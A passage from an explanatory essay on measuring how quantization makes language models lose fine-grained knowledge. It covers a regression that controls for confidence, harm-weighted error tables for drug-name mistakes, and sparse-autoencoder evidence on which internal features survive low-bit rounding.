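The bottom row should lose more than the top row in both columns if fine knowledge is more fragile, and the right-hand column should lose more than the left in both rows if rare knowledge is. Bio-VQA could supply many such questions, because Rayeed and colleagues divided the groups at each level into thirds by the number of pictures of each group in their source. That number is only a rough guide to how often a group appeared in a particular model's training data.

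A model has to know a distinction before compression can remove it. In Bio-VQA, when models named the correct part of a bird's body, 17 of the 18 did no better than chance at choosing the correct side. Left and right would otherwise be a good example of a fine distinction between common words, but a test on pictures would have to use another distinction, or the one model that could tell the sides apart.

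Difficulty is a more serious problem, because quantization mostly changes answers that the model was unsure of. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed, though the training may have altered other things too. Lotfi and colleagues found that the quantized model's predictions for individual tokens also changed most where the original model was unsure, with a rank correlation of 0.92. If the model is less sure of its answers to fine questions, more of those answers will change even if fineness itself has no effect.

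Researchers could therefore pair each fine question with a coarse one to which the full-precision model gave the same probability of the right answer. Alternatively, they could use all the questions and estimate the separate effects with a regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{lost})}{1-P(\text{lost})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{fine} + \beta_2\,\ln(\text{frequency}) + \beta_3\,\text{confidence}$$

Here "fine" is 1 for a fine question and 0 for a coarse one, and β₁ is the effect of fineness that rarity and confidence don't explain. If β₁ were near zero, compressed models would still lose fine distinctions first in practice, but only because the original model was less confident in those answers. A developer could then predict the losses from the original model's confidence, without labeling questions as fine or coarse.

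A drawback of matching is that coarse questions on which a model is unsure tend to be odd ones, such as whether coral is an animal or a plant, so results from them may not apply to ordinary coarse questions. It makes sense to report both the matched comparison, which is better evidence about the cause, and the drift for a normal mixture of questions, which is what users will experience.

### Weighting errors by harm

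Two compressed models with the same drift can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose a pharmacist gives a sibling error a weight of 1, because a plausible wrong drug is likely to go unnoticed. An answer from the wrong category gets 0.3, because most people would catch it, and a vague answer gets 0.1. The total harm is the sum of each weight times the number of answers of that type. The table applies these invented weights to the earlier example and to a second compressed version with the same accuracy at both levels.

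| Model | Exact | Vague | Sibling error | Wrong category | Drift | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 800 | 0 | 150 | 50 | – | 165 |
| Compressed, version 1 | 640 | 30 | 250 | 80 | 0.16 | 277 |
| Compressed, version 2 | 640 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0.16 | 124 |

Version 1 does more than twice as much harm as version 2. Version 2 also does less harm than the full-precision model, because it gives vague answers to many questions that the original answered falsely. This ranking depends on the weights assigned to vague and false answers. For someone who needs a specific answer immediately, a vague answer could do much more harm than its weight of 0.1 implies.

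Weights can also differ within a category. Mistaking morphine for hydromorphone should count for more than confusing two mild painkillers, and published lists of commonly confused drugs could help set the values. Evaluators should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily find a set that favours a particular model.

### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal signals might detect damage before it reaches the answers. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature is active on only some of the text, and researchers can often interpret what it responds to. Duan ran the same text through the original and rounded versions of a model and correlated each feature's activity in the two.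 A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9, was degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and was damaged below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

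At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. That improvement is somewhat suspect because the full-precision model itself scored poorly, with a perplexity of 459 in this test and 46 in a second one that gave it more context. Kurt measured 7.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable, but scores this poor suggest that the set-up didn't suit Gemma, and rounding may have happened to offset part of the problem. The 4-bit results also overstate the damage in an ordinary download, because Duan used simple rounding with one step size for each row of weights instead of one for each small block.

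Rounding to as few as 6 bits blurred features without making them disappear, as one would expect if rounding acts like noise. The strength of a feature's signal was the best single predictor of whether it survived. At 6 bits, 5 per cent of features in the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92 per cent in the strongest quarter. Once Duan controlled for signal strength, rare features were no more fragile than common ones. Pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount harmed largely the same features, and the rank correlation between damage from pruning and damage from rounding was 0.98.

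Duan did not label the features as coarse or fine, so the study doesn't measure drift. Someone could extend it by finding features that respond to birds in general and others that respond only to robins, then comparing how many of each survive compression. The four-animal network suggests that the general features should have stronger signals and last longer. Damaged features can suggest where to look for lost distinctions, but a blurred robin feature might still be enough to produce the word "robin", so confirming a loss requires testing the model's answers.

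Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models capture broad human categories but miss finer differences of meaning, and they attribute this to compression. They use "compression" to mean how economically a set of groups summarises many items. They didn't quantize or prune any models, so their result can't show what rounding the weights would do.

Their materials could still be useful. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. A program grouped the items by their embeddings in more than 40 models. At the best layer, the groups scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The embeddings reflected typicality much less well. For most models, people's ratings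 had a correlation below 0.2 with how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name.

A model could tell every robin from every penguin without treating the robin as the better example of a bird, so typicality isn't the kind of fine distinction at issue here. But running the same analysis on a model before and after quantization would show whether its broad categories stay in place. The old typicality ratings could also help test whether compressed models lose atypical items first, as patients with semantic dementia do. Shani and colleagues have published the data needed for that test.
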